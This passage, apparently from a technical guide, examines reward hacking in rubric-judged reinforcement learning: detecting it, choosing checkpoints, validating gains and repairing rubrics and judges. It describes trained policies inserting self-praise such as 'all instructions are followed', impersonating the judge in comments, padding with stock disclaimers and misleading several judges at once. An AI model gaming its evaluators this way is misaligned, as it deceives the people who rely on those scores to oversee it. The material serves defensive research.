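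All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Some alerts were too early or gave the wrong reason. With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent dated the HealthBench self-praise shortcut to within one step but described it as a format template, and it attributed the tone shortcut to verbosity. On the same self-praise run, Claude Code with the Haiku model reported length inflation at step 158, about 300 steps before the estimated onset.

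A developer should read the cited answers before changing the reward. Running the agent on logs from runs with no known shortcut would help estimate how often it raises false alarms.

The agent also read each log after training had ended, when it could compare early answers with later, fully developed examples of the shortcut. A live monitor at step 100 wouldn't have those, so these results are better evidence for diagnosis than for early warning. The agent also needs enough time to search. When the researchers tightly limited its tool calls, it often dated the onset near the end of the run. With a different underlying model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints of one run and dated the onset to step 631 instead of step 116.

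### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

One simple stopping rule is to run the reference evaluation every 50 steps and keep a checkpoint only if it scores more than 0.01 above the last one kept, starting from the untrained model. Training stops after three evaluations in a row with no new checkpoint kept, and the developer uses the last one kept. The rule does not use the training reward, which would have selected a checkpoint at or near the end of every run.

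Applied to the scores that Mahmoud and colleagues report, the rule would make these choices.

| Run and reference evaluation | Stop at step | Keep step | Score of kept checkpoint | Score at step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge, panel | 400 | 250 | 0.379 | 0.360 |
| Science, weak judge, panel | 350 | 200 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Medicine, weak judge, HealthBench | 350 | 200 | 0.293 | 0.277 |
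| Medicine, strong judge, HealthBench | 450 | 300 | 0.317 | 0.316 |

Halving the margin to 0.005 leads to the same four choices. For a new run, the developer should base the margin on how much scores vary when the same checkpoint is evaluated repeatedly, so that noise doesn't count as progress.

The best checkpoint of the weak medical run differs between the two evaluations, but the choice matters little. The HealthBench score was still 0.291 at step 250. In science, stopping early would save computation and avoid another 250 steps of training on new credits that are mostly false, but it would not improve the panel score.

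The developer should pause and read answers when the exploitation rate rises or a phrase spreads quickly, even if the reference score is still improving. If grading every checkpoint with a full panel is too expensive, the developer can use the self-internalization gap to choose a few for the panel to grade.

The developer should also compare the kept checkpoint with the starting model using judges that don't have the rubric, and reject the checkpoint if the judges clearly prefer the starting model. The final checkpoint of the strong medical run would fail this test despite its good HealthBench score. If earlier checkpoints fail too, stopping earlier won't help, and the developer has to change the reward.

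## Testing whether the trained model improved

Once the developer has chosen a checkpoint, the training judge can score its answers to questions it never saw in training. This can detect a policy that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned what the judge rewards, because the judge rewards the same things on every prompt. If the medical assistant's average rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 5, that would show that the policy had learned something that raises scores on new questions, but this could be ending every answer with the stock disclaimer.

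The developer therefore has to vary the scoring too. Mahmoud and colleagues did part of this by replacing the training judge and then removing the rubric, which reversed the verdict on their medical policy. But a reversal doesn't show how much of a gain is specific to one scale, how much any training of this kind would have produced, and how much reflects the construct. Separating these requires training more than one policy.

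### Traits and methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Campbell and Fiske argued that every score on a psychological test reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations between the scores in one matrix.

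Suppose employees rate their own honesty and sociability on a questionnaire, and their colleagues rate them on both traits. If the questionnaire measures honesty, employees who rate themselves as honest should also get high honesty ratings from their colleagues, which is called convergent validity. The questionnaire also needs discriminant validity, meaning its honesty scores shouldn't track its sociability scores just because both come from the same questionnaire. If self-rated honesty correlates 0.6 with self-rated sociability but only 0.2 with colleagues' ratings of honesty, the questionnaire probably measures how flatteringly people describe themselves.

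Campbell and Fiske also held that the methods should differ as much as possible, because agreement between very different methods is the evidence for validity. If the methods are very similar, their agreement mostly shows reliability.

### Three policies and four tests

For a trained policy, the construct takes the place of the trait and the scoring form takes the place of the method. A developer will have too few policies for useful correlations, so the comparison uses gains over the base model instead. From the same base model, with the same prompts, judge and number of training steps, the developer trains three policies:

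- one on the original scale, where 5 means "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty"
- one on a reworded scale for the same construct, where 5 means "openly says what is not known"
- one on a scale of the same form with an irrelevant target, where 5 means "explicitly compares something to an everyday object"

The third policy is needed because training can change many things that nobody meant to reward. Even training under a rubric about everyday objects can raise honesty scores if it makes answers longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Kim and Choi's paired runs served the same purpose by using a second judge that favoured a different animal.

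The irrelevant scale should also affect training about as strongly as the original. The base model's answers should satisfy both scales about equally often, and the judge should apply both about equally consistently. If the base model almost never mentions an everyday object, training will have little to reinforce, and the third policy will hardly differ from the base model.

All three policies and the base model then answer the same new questions and take four tests. The first test uses the original scale, and the second uses the reworded one. In the third, readers compare two answers to the same question, shown in random order, without a rubric or knowing which model wrote which. The fourth measures behaviour that can be checked against correct answers, such as calibration for the medical assistant.

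To measure calibration, the developer asks questions with known answers and has the assistant state its confidence in each reply. If $c_i$ is the confidence on question $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 when the reply is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$ is the Brier score, where lower is better. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.21. Another assistant is also right 70% of the time, but it scores 0.17 because it states 90% confidence on the easier half of the questions, where it gets 90% right, and 50% on the harder half, where it gets 50% right. Its score is better because its stated confidence separates easier questions from harder ones, which a stock disclaimer can't do. The Brier score also improves when the assistant gets more answers right, so the developer should report accuracy next to it.

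### Invented results for the medical assistant

The gains below are invented. Each is the change in score from the base model, divided by the standard deviation of the base model's scores on that test. The sign is set so that a positive number is an improvement.

| Policy trained on | Original scale | Reworded scale | Blind comparison | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
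| Reworded scale | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant scale | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A blind comparison produces a win rate, which the developer has to convert to the same units. If the quality of both models' answers follows a normal distribution with the same spread, a gain of $d$ standard deviations corresponds to a win rate of

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. A gain of 0.2 means that readers prefer the trained policy 56% of the time. Gains of 0.9 and 1.5 would correspond to 74% and 86%, so the first policy looks far better on the scales than it does to the readers.

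The first row alone can't explain the drop from 1.5 to 0.9. The policy may have learned the exact wording of its scale, or scores on the reworded scale may be harder to raise. The second policy helps to separate these explanations. If $g_{ab}$ is the gain of the policy trained on scale $a$ and tested on scale $b$, the advantage of being tested on the training scale is

$$F = \frac{g_{11}+g_{22}}{2}-\frac{g_{12}+g_{21}}{2} = \frac{1.5+1.4}{2}-\frac{0.9+1.0}{2} = 0.5$$

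Each scale appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any fixed amount that a scale adds to every policy's gain cancels. Policies gained an average of 1.45 on the scale they were trained on and 0.95 on the other scale. The policy trained on the irrelevant target gained 0.4 on the same scales. The 1.45 therefore splits into 0.5 that is specific to the training scale, 0.4 from training in general, and 0.55 that the two honesty scales share.

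The 0.55 is weak evidence of greater honesty because the two scales differ only in wording and the stock disclaimer satisfies both. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the scales are similar methods. The two most different methods are the blind comparison and calibration, and the first policy gained only 0.1 on each compared with the irrelevant policy. It probably learned to write what scales of this kind reward and became at most slightly more honest.

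The developer can test whether the disclaimers explain the shared 0.55 by deleting them from the trained policy's answers and rescoring the answers. If the 0.55 disappears, the disclaimers accounted for it. If most of it remains, the answers changed in some other way that both scales reward, which may or may not be greater honesty.

The policy may still have improved even if readers show no preference for its answers and its calibration doesn't change. Readers who choose the better answer overall may dislike hedging, or the answers may have become more honest but harder to read. A narrower test would ask readers which answer gives a better idea of how certain the evidence is. Readers may also be unable to notice honesty about evidence. To find out, the developer can mix in pairs in which an expert has edited one answer to match the evidence better. If readers don't prefer the edited answers,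 their indifference to the trained policy's answers is only weak evidence that it didn't improve. Calibration is measured from the confidence the assistant states when asked for it, so a policy could hedge better in its prose without any change in measured calibration.

Noise also affects the comparison between columns. When judge noise makes up 40% of the variance in a test's scores, the standard deviation is about 29% larger than it would be without noise, so a gain measured in standard deviations looks smaller. A gain of 0.9 standard deviations would be about 1.16 without the noise. Blind comparisons are subject to sampling noise as well. With 300 comparisons, the 95% margin on a win rate near 50% is about 5.7 percentage points. Even if readers truly preferred the trained policy 56% of the time, the result would be indistinguishable from a tie about half the time.

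More questions reduce that margin but don't show whether another training run would give the same result. Testing that requires training each policy several times with different random seeds. If three runs on the original scale gave blind-comparison gains of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the mean would be 0.2, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. Five runs with the same spread would still leave a margin of nearly 0.4. The gain of 1.5 on the training scale would probably be clear even with so few runs, but the gains that matter most are small and would need more runs to detect.

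### Editing the trained policy's answers

Several training runs per scale may be too expensive, and a developer often has only one finished policy to examine. The Evaluator Stress Test edits a policy's own answers, during or after training, to give some information about what their high scores depend on. The earlier tests of invariance and construct sensitivity edited ordinary answers to examine the judge. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes the version of the stress test presented at the ACL conference in July 2026.

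The procedure first changes an answer's format and keeps its content, for instance by turning bullets into paragraphs or removing headings. It then changes the content and keeps the format. Each kind of edit has five variants, and format edits must keep the length within 5%. If $J$ is the judge's score and $T$ an edit, the average drops are

$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = \mathbb{E}\left[J(y)-J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))\right], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \mathbb{E}\left[J(y)-J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))\right]$$

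and the test statistic is the format's share of the total drop:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A $G$ above 0.6 suggests that the policy is exploiting format. In one example of a legitimate improvement, format edits lowered the score by 0.08 and content edits lowered it by 0.15, which gives a $G$ of 0.35.

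In the matching example of exploitation, the drops were 0.31 and −0.12. The negative drop means that the score rose when the content changed. The formula gives $G$ = 1.63, although Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1. When one drop is negative, the two can nearly cancel in the denominator, and $G$ can take almost any value. The developer should therefore look at the two drops separately.

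The direction of an edit also matters, because showing that a policy's high scores depend on bullets requires removing them. Akter and colleagues report that converting paragraphs to bullets and adding headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, and they take this as evidence of format exploitation. But by their own definition, an edit that raises the score makes $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ negative. Their result shows only that the judge gives higher scores to text with this formatting.

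A more basic problem is that the content edits, which paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, had to pass the same automatic checks for unchanged meaning as the format edits. A good judge should barely react to a faithful paraphrase, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ would be close to zero, and even a slight preference for bullets would push $G$ towards 1. In a developer's own test, content edits should make the answer worse in a known way, such as by deleting the sentence that says the trials were small.

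Akter and colleagues tested a larger detection system on language models. The system includes these edits, tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, and looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. The experiments covered summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations, using two sizes of Llama 3 and two judges. Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses for gaming. Most of the detailed tables give an overall precision of 71.7% (the share of the system's alerts that were right) and a recall of 75.2% (the share of gamed responses it found). The abstract gives 74.2% and 78.6%, which match the result for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge.

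The edits contributed only part of this. Without them, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.694. The early-warning claim is also hard to assess. The system is said to raise an alert three checkpoints before people notice a decline, but the reported alerts came at the third and fourth checkpoints, and its protocol allows none during the first five.

| Kind of gaming | Share found by the edits alone |
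|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% |
| Made-up citations | 18.3% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless | 11.7% |

The figures are low because the method edits formatting, and a false claim stays false whether it appears in a bullet or a paragraph. The method would probably also miss the medical assistant's disclaimer, which survives every format edit. Tracking the correlation with human ratings found 67% to 71% of the cases in the last three rows, but it requires those ratings.

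The abstract also gives a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports the same two figures for a set of six detectors, which look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions or a reward that no longer tracks task performance. None of the detectors edits an output to compare scores, so these figures don't support using format and content edits on text.

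### Why a second judge may not help

A developer who can't afford readers will often ask another language model to score the trained policy. Whether this helps depends on how the judges' errors change with training. If $E$ is a judge's average error on a model's answers, then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{real gain} + (E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}})$$

A judge that overrates the base model and the trained model by the same amount still measures the gain correctly. The measured gain is wrong when training changes how often answers contain something the judge scores incorrectly. Adding a second judge reveals this only if training changes the second judge's error by a different amount.

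A smaller gain under a second judge can still be hard to interpret. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts with complex instructions, using Gemini-3-Flash to judge about seven yes/no criteria per prompt. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023, so about 40% of the improvement seems to have been specific to the training judge.

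The second judge scored newly generated answers, so both the judge and the answers changed. The first gain is also biased upward, because Rao and Callison-Burch evaluated ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts and reported the best one, whose lead may be partly luck. Their effect size implies a standard error of roughly 0.017 for the gain. If the ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would add about 0.026 by chance. The true bias is probably smaller, because every checkpoint was tested on the same prompts and against the same baseline, so the errors are not independent. It could still account for much of the 0.016 difference between the two gains, and so could ordinary sampling error.

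Having both judges score both sets of answers would separate the effect of the judge from that of the new answers. With 81 prompts, two models and about seven criteria per prompt, that would take roughly 1,200 more verdicts for each missing combination. Confirming the gain would still require prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran IFEval, where programs check the answers. Eight of nine kinds of instruction showed no decline, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. On the 81 prompts, the trained model's answers were a third shorter, so added length doesn't explain the higher scores.

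Agreement between judges can be more misleading than disagreement. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as a reference judge. It also labelled the data for smaller judges, which were then used to train policies. When the smaller judges gave scores directly, the training reward rose while the reference judge's scores eventually fell, which exposed the reward hacking. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the policies also did well with the reference judge and on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge. One small policy ranked above several leading models on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks.

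These policies had learned to write answers that misled all the judges. The reference judge was misled even though its instructions included a rule against answers written to win high scores, and Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers. The reference judge wasn't fully independent, since the training judges had learned from its labels, but they had not learned from the Arena-Hard judge. The false claims of compliance described earlier also came with a higher Arena-Hard score. When a small model suddenly outranks much larger ones, the developer should read a sample of its answers before believing the result.

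Judges can also all be competent but measure the wrong thing. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) studied teams of three language-model agents planning a trip, where the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. The agents exchanged no messages in some trials, and in others each agent's output went to the other two. A GPT-4o-mini judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. The share of facts contradicted was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with them. In an earlier version of the study, Rodrigues had interpreted such an increase as errors spreading from agent to agent, but the current version withdraws that claim.

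An agent that wrote "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" was wrongly flagged for mentioning Lisbon. To measure the effect, Rodrigues had three judges from different companies review 1,832 outputs. For each of six facts, the judges decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the right value, or didn't mention the fact.

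| What counts as an error | Effect of sharing outputs |
|---|---|
| Any wrong value, original judge | +0.265 |
| Any wrong value, three new judges | +0.200 |
| Only wrong values that the output asserts | −0.021 |

The false effect mostly remained with different judges, but it disappeared when the question changed. Of the 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, none asserted the wrong destination by majority verdict, and 49 attributed it to someone else. The original judge's errors would have cancelled if they had been equally common in both conditions, but sharing outputs gave the agents something to report, so the judge made more errors when agents shared outputs.

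Training a policy can produce the same pattern. If the medical assistant learns to correct common myths, its answers will mention more false claims in order to reject them, and a judge that counts rejected claims as false statements will report more errors. The bias can also favour the trained policy. If a judge treats every disclaimer as a sign of honesty and training makes disclaimers more frequent, the policy will score higher on honesty even if its answers are no more honest.

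Rodrigues took two precautions that also apply to testing a trained model. Before making any of the new judge calls, he wrote down which conclusion would follow from each possible result, so he couldn't choose an interpretation afterwards. He also compared teams with and without planted errors to check that the stricter measure could rise, and it rose by 0.12. This check was limited because nearly all the rise came from the agent whose instructions contained the error.

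The evidence is also limited because the experiment compared ways of communicating, not trained policies, and its main result rests on ten trials with shared outputs. In later trials, the result was −0.051 when both judges had to agree that an output asserted an error, but +0.016 when one judge was enough. No human labels yet confirm the judges' distinction between asserting an error and reporting one.

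### A case where programs also found a gain

A model trained with rubrics can do well on very different tests. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined three rewards: a rubric written in advance for each prompt, a holistic rating made without the rubric, and programs that check explicit constraints such as word limits. To compare the parts, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B several times, changing only the reward. They also trained it with Skywork, an existing reward model that scores answers without a written rubric.

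| Reward | IFEval, checked by programs | WritingBench, scored by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Holistic rating only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and holistic rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, holistic rating and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The Skywork policy scored slightly higher than the rubric policy on WritingBench. On IFEval, however, it followed instructions a little less well than the untrained model, while the rubric policy improved by 7.6 points. A developer who looked only at WritingBench would miss this difference. The rubric-only reward used no programs, so the policy couldn't have made that gain by learning to pass their checks. The gain from adding programs is weaker evidence, because IFEval tests the same kind of constraint that the programs reward.

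A holistic rating with no rubric produced almost the same gain on IFEval, so the rubric mainly added a higher writing score from another language model. The reported error margins appear to come from repeated evaluations, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Weng and colleagues also ran a blind comparison with language-model judges, which saw each pair in both orders, and with three ordinary users. This was a small check, not a full human evaluation. Ordinary users can tell whether a text is clear and follows the prompt, but they would be less able to tell whether a medical answer expresses the right amount of doubt. For the medical assistant, the readers should therefore include physicians who know the evidence.

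## Repairing a reward that fails the tests

A reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria, because the criteria leave something out, or because the scores depend on the scoring format. The repair has to match the fault, and the tests described earlier usually show which fault is present.

| What the tests show | Fault | Repairs that can help | Repair that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges with the same rubric reject credit that the training judge gives | Judge error | A stronger or retrained judge, required quotations, programs, a critic | Adding criteria that the same judge will also misapply |
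| Strong judges prefer the trained model with the rubric but the original without it | Missing or badly written criteria | Rewriting or adding criteria | A stronger judge |
| Reversing or rewording the scale changes the order of the answers | Sensitivity to the scoring form | Averaging both directions, varying the wording, a less sensitive judge | Adding criteria |

A stronger judge can't make up for a criterion that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with their stronger judge, and Shan and Shao present it as a case of reward hacking under strong verification. The judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric put little weight on errors or padding.

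Better criteria also can't fix a judge that responds to the numbers on a scale rather than to their written definitions. If a judge tends to give confident answers higher numbers, whatever the numbers mean, it will overrate those answers on any scale where high is good.

*CARE* (2026), which describes a method for updating rubrics during training, further divides rubric faults into flawed criteria, which need rewriting, and incomplete coverage, which needs a new criterion. The medical assistant's "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty" needs rewriting because a stock disclaimer satisfies it. If the rubric ignores invented statistics, it needs a new criterion that covers them. In *CARE*, the sign of either fault is a pair of responses with similar rubric scores but very different quality.

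### Correcting the judge

The simplest repair for judge error is a stronger judge, but a training run can take a million judge calls, so developers often want something cheaper. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained their existing judge, Llama 4 Maverick. They first trained it on experts' verdicts and reasons for about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts to reward it for matching the experts. Its F1 score against human verdicts on held-out examples rose from 0.515 to 0.728, close to the 0.723 scored by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. They also report that policies exploited the retrained judge less than the original, but they support this with examples rather than measurements.

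A developer can also make the judge quote evidence for the marks it gives. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. When regrading such answers, the judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. Under this rule, "this answer fully explains the mechanism" earns nothing, because it isn't an explanation. But the rule corrects only the judge's errors, not flaws in the rubric. If a criterion is "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty", the judge can still quote a stock disclaimer to support it.

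*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the judge fewer chances to make mistakes. Programs check the criteria they can, and the judge scores the rest, seeing only the material it needs. If the judge reads only the paragraph on dosage, a boast at the end of the answer can't raise the dosage score.

### Giving the judge a critic

A weak judge may make fewer errors if another model points out the flaws in an answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, without using the answer key in training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One model acted as both the generator, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which wrote a short case against a solution. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided eight times whether the final answer was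 right. If six verdicts favoured the generator, the generator got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for many more steps. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

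The answer key makes this evidence unusually independent, because a policy can't raise its accuracy by pleasing a judge.

Critics can exploit judges too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. When they let the generator reply, accuracy returned almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Debate also needed more training steps, since half of each batch trained the critic and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter.

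It is unclear how well debate would work with a rubric. The judge only had to decide whether a final answer was right, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect where no objective answer exists. Debate also does not change the criteria. A critic could point out that an answer about antibiotics expresses needless doubt, but a judge applying the criterion "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty" would still have to give it a 5.

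### Penalising known tricks

Developers who know how a policy games the reward can write a criterion against that behaviour. The policies that He and colleagues trained began adding claims that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed", so the researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One tested whether the response was clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other tested whether its last sentence was complete. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also studied how their policy gamed its scores, for instance through sycophancy, and wrote "defense rubrics" to penalise that behaviour.

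How much such a criterion deters the policy depends on how the reward combines the scores. Suppose an answer meets five of seven equally weighted criteria, and self-praise leads the judge to credit the other two. With the two added criteria, an honest version of the answer scores 7/9. The self-praising version fails only the criterion about clean responses and scores 8/9, so self-praise still raises the reward. The reward used by He and colleagues was 1 when an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so both versions would get 0. But when no answer in a group meets every criterion, the policy learns nothing from that group.

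There is little evidence for the added criteria. He and colleagues report that the oddities returned when they removed the criteria, but they give no counts. Their full method had some independent testing. It raised the AdvancedIF benchmark score from 51.4% to 58.1%, with o3-mini as the judge instead of the retrained Llama model. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, but there was little room for improvement. Neither result shows how much the two criteria contributed.

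### Attacking the rubric before training

A criterion against a known trick usually comes after a policy has learned the trick. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe, tries to find tricks before training. A language model writes a rubric for a prompt, and the method then repeats these steps:

1. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious defect, which it also describes.
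2. The judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a second model that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. If so, a repair model revises the rubric.
4. The judge scores the same answer again. The method accepts the revision only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the repair added a check on the location. For the medical assistant, the attacker could submit the stock disclaimer under the answer about antibiotics.

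Repairs worked better when the attacker wrote an actual answer than when it only described possible defects. With descriptions alone, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 71.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 77.1% for the full method. The description-only repairs made the rubrics worse on two of the nine test sets, perhaps because unconfirmed defects led to criteria that penalised good answers. The full method barely lengthened the rubrics, which grew from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests.

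Roy and colleagues tested their edits to criteria only on judges, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies. They wrote rubrics for 2,000 real user queries and trained three small models with GRPO. The table shows two of the tests. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's, and the results here are corrected for length. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench. The competing methods include the refinement procedure from *Chasing the Tail*.

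| Policy and test | Before training | Original rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench-Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
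| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks, including all those that controlled for length or style. But its lead over the best competitor was often small, and the reported scores don't show how much results vary between training runs.

The measurement was also only partly independent of the reward, because GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge and GPT-4.1, from the same family, judged every test of the policies. A preference that the two models share would raise both the reward and the test scores. The repaired rubrics also worked better with judges from other families, which suggests that the repairs don't depend on one judge, but that test used fixed answers rather than answers from the trained policies. Having one of those judges regrade the policies' answers would be an easy and informative check. Comparing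 the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's during training would show directly whether the repaired rubrics delay reward hacking.

The method needs several rounds of model calls for each prompt, but these run only once, before training. A more serious limitation is that its models can repair only the rubric defects they detect. If the second model misclassifies a false medical claim as true, it can approve a revision that rewards the claim.

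### Adding criteria during training

A policy may find exploits that an attacking model missed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training, deriving them from comparisons between the current policy's responses and those of a reference policy. If the medical assistant has begun to add disclaimers everywhere, comparing its answers with older ones could reveal the change and lead to a criterion against it.

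*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. The tests include AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use model judges, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. A gain on GPQA wouldn't depend on a judge, but 8% is the largest gain across all the tests, so it doesn't show how much the policy improved on GPQA.

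When the criteria change during a run, a drop in the training reward may reflect a stricter rubric instead of worse answers, so the developer also needs a reference evaluation with fixed criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that methods that update the rubric during training can respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so it makes sense to try to exploit the rubric first and update it later.

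### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria as written but keep changing which of them count. They borrow the idea from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. For each prompt in a training step, the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses.
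2. The judge grades every response on every criterion, as usual.
3. The training code leaves out a random share $f$ of the criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

The next time the prompt comes up, the code makes a new selection. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that counts and 0 for one that doesn't, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion and 0 if not, the reward is

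$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All 16 responses are scored on the same selection of criteria. Otherwise, one response could beat another just because its criteria were easier. If two answers from the medical assistant differ only in a disclaimer, they tie whenever the selection leaves out the criterion about uncertainty, and the policy learns nothing about disclaimers from that pair.

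Dropout adds more noise to an advantage that comes from one criterion than to one spread across several. Suppose the code drops each criterion with a probability of 50%. One answer leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. Both leads average 3 points after dropout, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second only 1.2. The first lead disappears half the time, while the second disappears about once in 64 times. Dropout may therefore slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion.

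This can't be the whole explanation, because such noise tends to cancel over many prompts. A disclaimer that earns credit half the time still never lowers the score. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat the argument as motivation, not an established mechanism.

### The gap between judges and the overclaim fraction

To measure reward hacking, Yang, Guo and colleagues had two judges grade the policy's answers every 20 steps, always with the full rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate described earlier, it includes old credits as well as new ones.

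On the final medical answers from the 8-billion-parameter policy trained without dropout, the training judge credited 87.7% of the positively weighted criteria and the stronger judge credited 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%, and the training judge wrongly rejected another 2.5% of the criteria. The gap is the difference between those two figures, so it came from unearned credit, slightly offset by wrong rejections.

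A gap between the two judges' scores could just mean that the stronger judge is stricter, so Yang, Guo and colleagues checked whether the scores moved apart during training. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

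| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Late score | Late overclaim | Science: best score | Late score | Late overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

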